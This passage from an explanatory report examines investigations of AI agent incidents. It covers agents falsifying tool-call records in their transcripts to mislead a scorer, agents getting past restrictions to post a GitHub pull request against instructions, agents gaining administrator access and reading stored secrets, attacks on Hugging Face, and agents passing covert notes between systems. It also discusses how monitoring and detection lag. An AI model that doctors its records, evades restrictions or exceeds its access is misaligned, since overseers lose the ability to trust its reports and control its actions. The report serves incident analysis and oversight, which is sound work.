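If the agent saw the time 10:00 and then, 40 steps later, 10:20, the formula estimates that the tenth step happened at 10:05, because it treats all steps as equally long. If the second step was a test that ran for 15 minutes, the tenth step happened after 10:15.

To check the method, the investigators hid clock readings they already had and estimated them from the others. Over about 139,000 trials, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. These results slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because clock readings tend to cluster and more of the trials fell where there were many of them. Near the start or end of a session, an estimate could be wrong by hours.

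Errors of a few minutes don't matter much in an account of how an attack developed over three days, but they would matter if Dana's company had to decide which of two queries in the same minute came from its agent. A platform can avoid the problem by recording the time of each tool call as it happens, which is much easier than estimating it later.

### Transcripts that the agents had altered

The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached an answer. Many therefore looked for ways to falsify the transcripts, and some succeeded. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contain a tool call whose recorded command or result is false. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST".

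All the falsified calls the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. The investigators can't rule out subtler ones, which would be designed to be harder to find. An earlier search for deception had missed the experiments they did find.

OpenAI's report appears to contradict this, stating that none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both reports could be correct if those logs were different from the one that Wijk and colleagues received, but OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy. The investigators' account is more specific and includes a count and examples.

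In this case an agent changed the record of what a tool had done, whereas the Replit agent's transcript would have accurately recorded a false statement. A hash chain wouldn't have exposed the change, because the platform would have hashed the false result as it arrived. A reviewer would need a separate log to detect it, either from the machine that ran the command or from the service that received the request.

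The agents also tried to delete earlier parts of their transcripts, but Wijk and colleagues found no case where this worked. Some agents edited log files they could reach, but this did not change the transcripts, which OpenAI had recorded separately.

Ordinary faults removed more of the record than the agents did. The agents' environments sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased the most recent part of the transcript and of the agent's memory. The investigators estimate that these resets erased the records of 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from such a lost period. Both were by the same agent, which later found messages on the board that it had written but that were no longer in its memory. The resets didn't erase them from the board because it was a separate system.

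The board's reliability is less certain. Agents had gained administrator rights on the system where it ran by 19 July, and OpenAI didn't copy it until 20 July, so the agents could have changed or deleted entries first. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to do it. Still, an earlier copy would have been better evidence, because slow detection gives agents more time to alter records.

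### Too much to read

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes), and three people couldn't read 1,300 transcripts in six days. They gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack, though it ran only about 5% of the agents involved.

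The investigators list several of the AI analysts' mistakes. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised a harmful pull request to a private Hugging Face repository without making clear that it was deceptive. The attacking agent had titled the request "Draft: CI diagnostics", which sounds like a routine test, so a reviewer who skimmed a list of titles could easily have made the same mistake.

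Wijk and colleagues also can't rule out that the analysts misled them on purpose, although they saw no sign of it. They say that people with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the team couldn't have covered this much material without AI help.

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, so the investigators couldn't question it or rerun it to test their explanations. They still don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

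Few companies could carry out an investigation like this. OpenAI built the models, ran the agents and had their unedited reasoning. Dana's employer would have a transcript without the reasoning, and perhaps one person who could spend an afternoon reviewing it.

### A pull request that should have been a Slack message

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes what happened when a few employees used an internal model that can work on its own for long periods. IT Brief UK gives the details of one failure, in which the model found an improvement while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Its instructions were to report the results only in Slack. Instead, it spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions that should have stopped it from posting elsewhere, then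 opened a pull request on GitHub, as the contest's public rules tell participants to do.

Opening a pull request is an ordinary event, and this one followed the contest's rules. It was wrong only because of an instruction in another system, so a reviewer would need that system's records as well as GitHub's audit log to see the fault.

Closing the pull request wouldn't fully undo the mistake either, because it is in a public repository and someone may already have read or copied it.

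OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring limited access, it built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to behave better on long tasks, and gave users more visibility into and control over what the model was doing. It also added monitoring of whole trajectories, the full sequences of steps in tasks. This suits the failure because the pull request might pass a check on its own, but the full trajectory also includes the instruction to use only Slack and the hour of attempts to get around a block.

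### How long it took to notice

The table lists four events from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts of the July attack and the weeks before it. The delays run from the start of each event.

| Event | Started | Who noticed, and how | Time until someone noticed | Time until they linked it to OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents leave messages in OpenAI's package repository | 12 May | An OpenAI team that observed an agent | About 2 weeks | About 2 weeks |
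| Agents gain administrator access to the repository | 26 June | OpenAI's responders, after the repository went down | 9 days | 9 days |
| Agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, from security telemetry | Less than 3 days | 9 days |
| Agents break into more of OpenAI's own systems | 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool, from unusual API calls | Same day | Same day |

The first delay in the third row assumes that Hugging Face had noticed the attack by 13 July, when it cut off the agents' access. OpenAI made the connection four days after the public disclosure and a week after the attack ended.

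For the incident in the last row, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and created a new administrator account. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used the sensor credentials to interfere with the monitoring.

These cases are good evidence that records let investigators reconstruct what agents did, even when there are a thousand agents and some of them falsify their transcripts, but much weaker evidence that anyone is monitoring the agents. The administrator access in the second row was discovered because the agents had overloaded a server with messages. If they had sent fewer, it might have gone unnoticed for longer.

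OpenAI's later review of old transcripts supports the same conclusion. It showed that agents had learned during training to pass notes through systems not meant for that purpose, and OpenAI now dates the first file an agent wrote to the repository to 20 April. The evidence already existed, but OpenAI didn't look for it until the July attack prompted it to.

A list of known incidents also makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose ten incidents start on 1 July, and five are discovered within a week and the other five after six months. A list made in October would include only the first five, with an average delay of under a week, although the average for all ten is about three months. Neither average would include incidents that nobody ever discovers.
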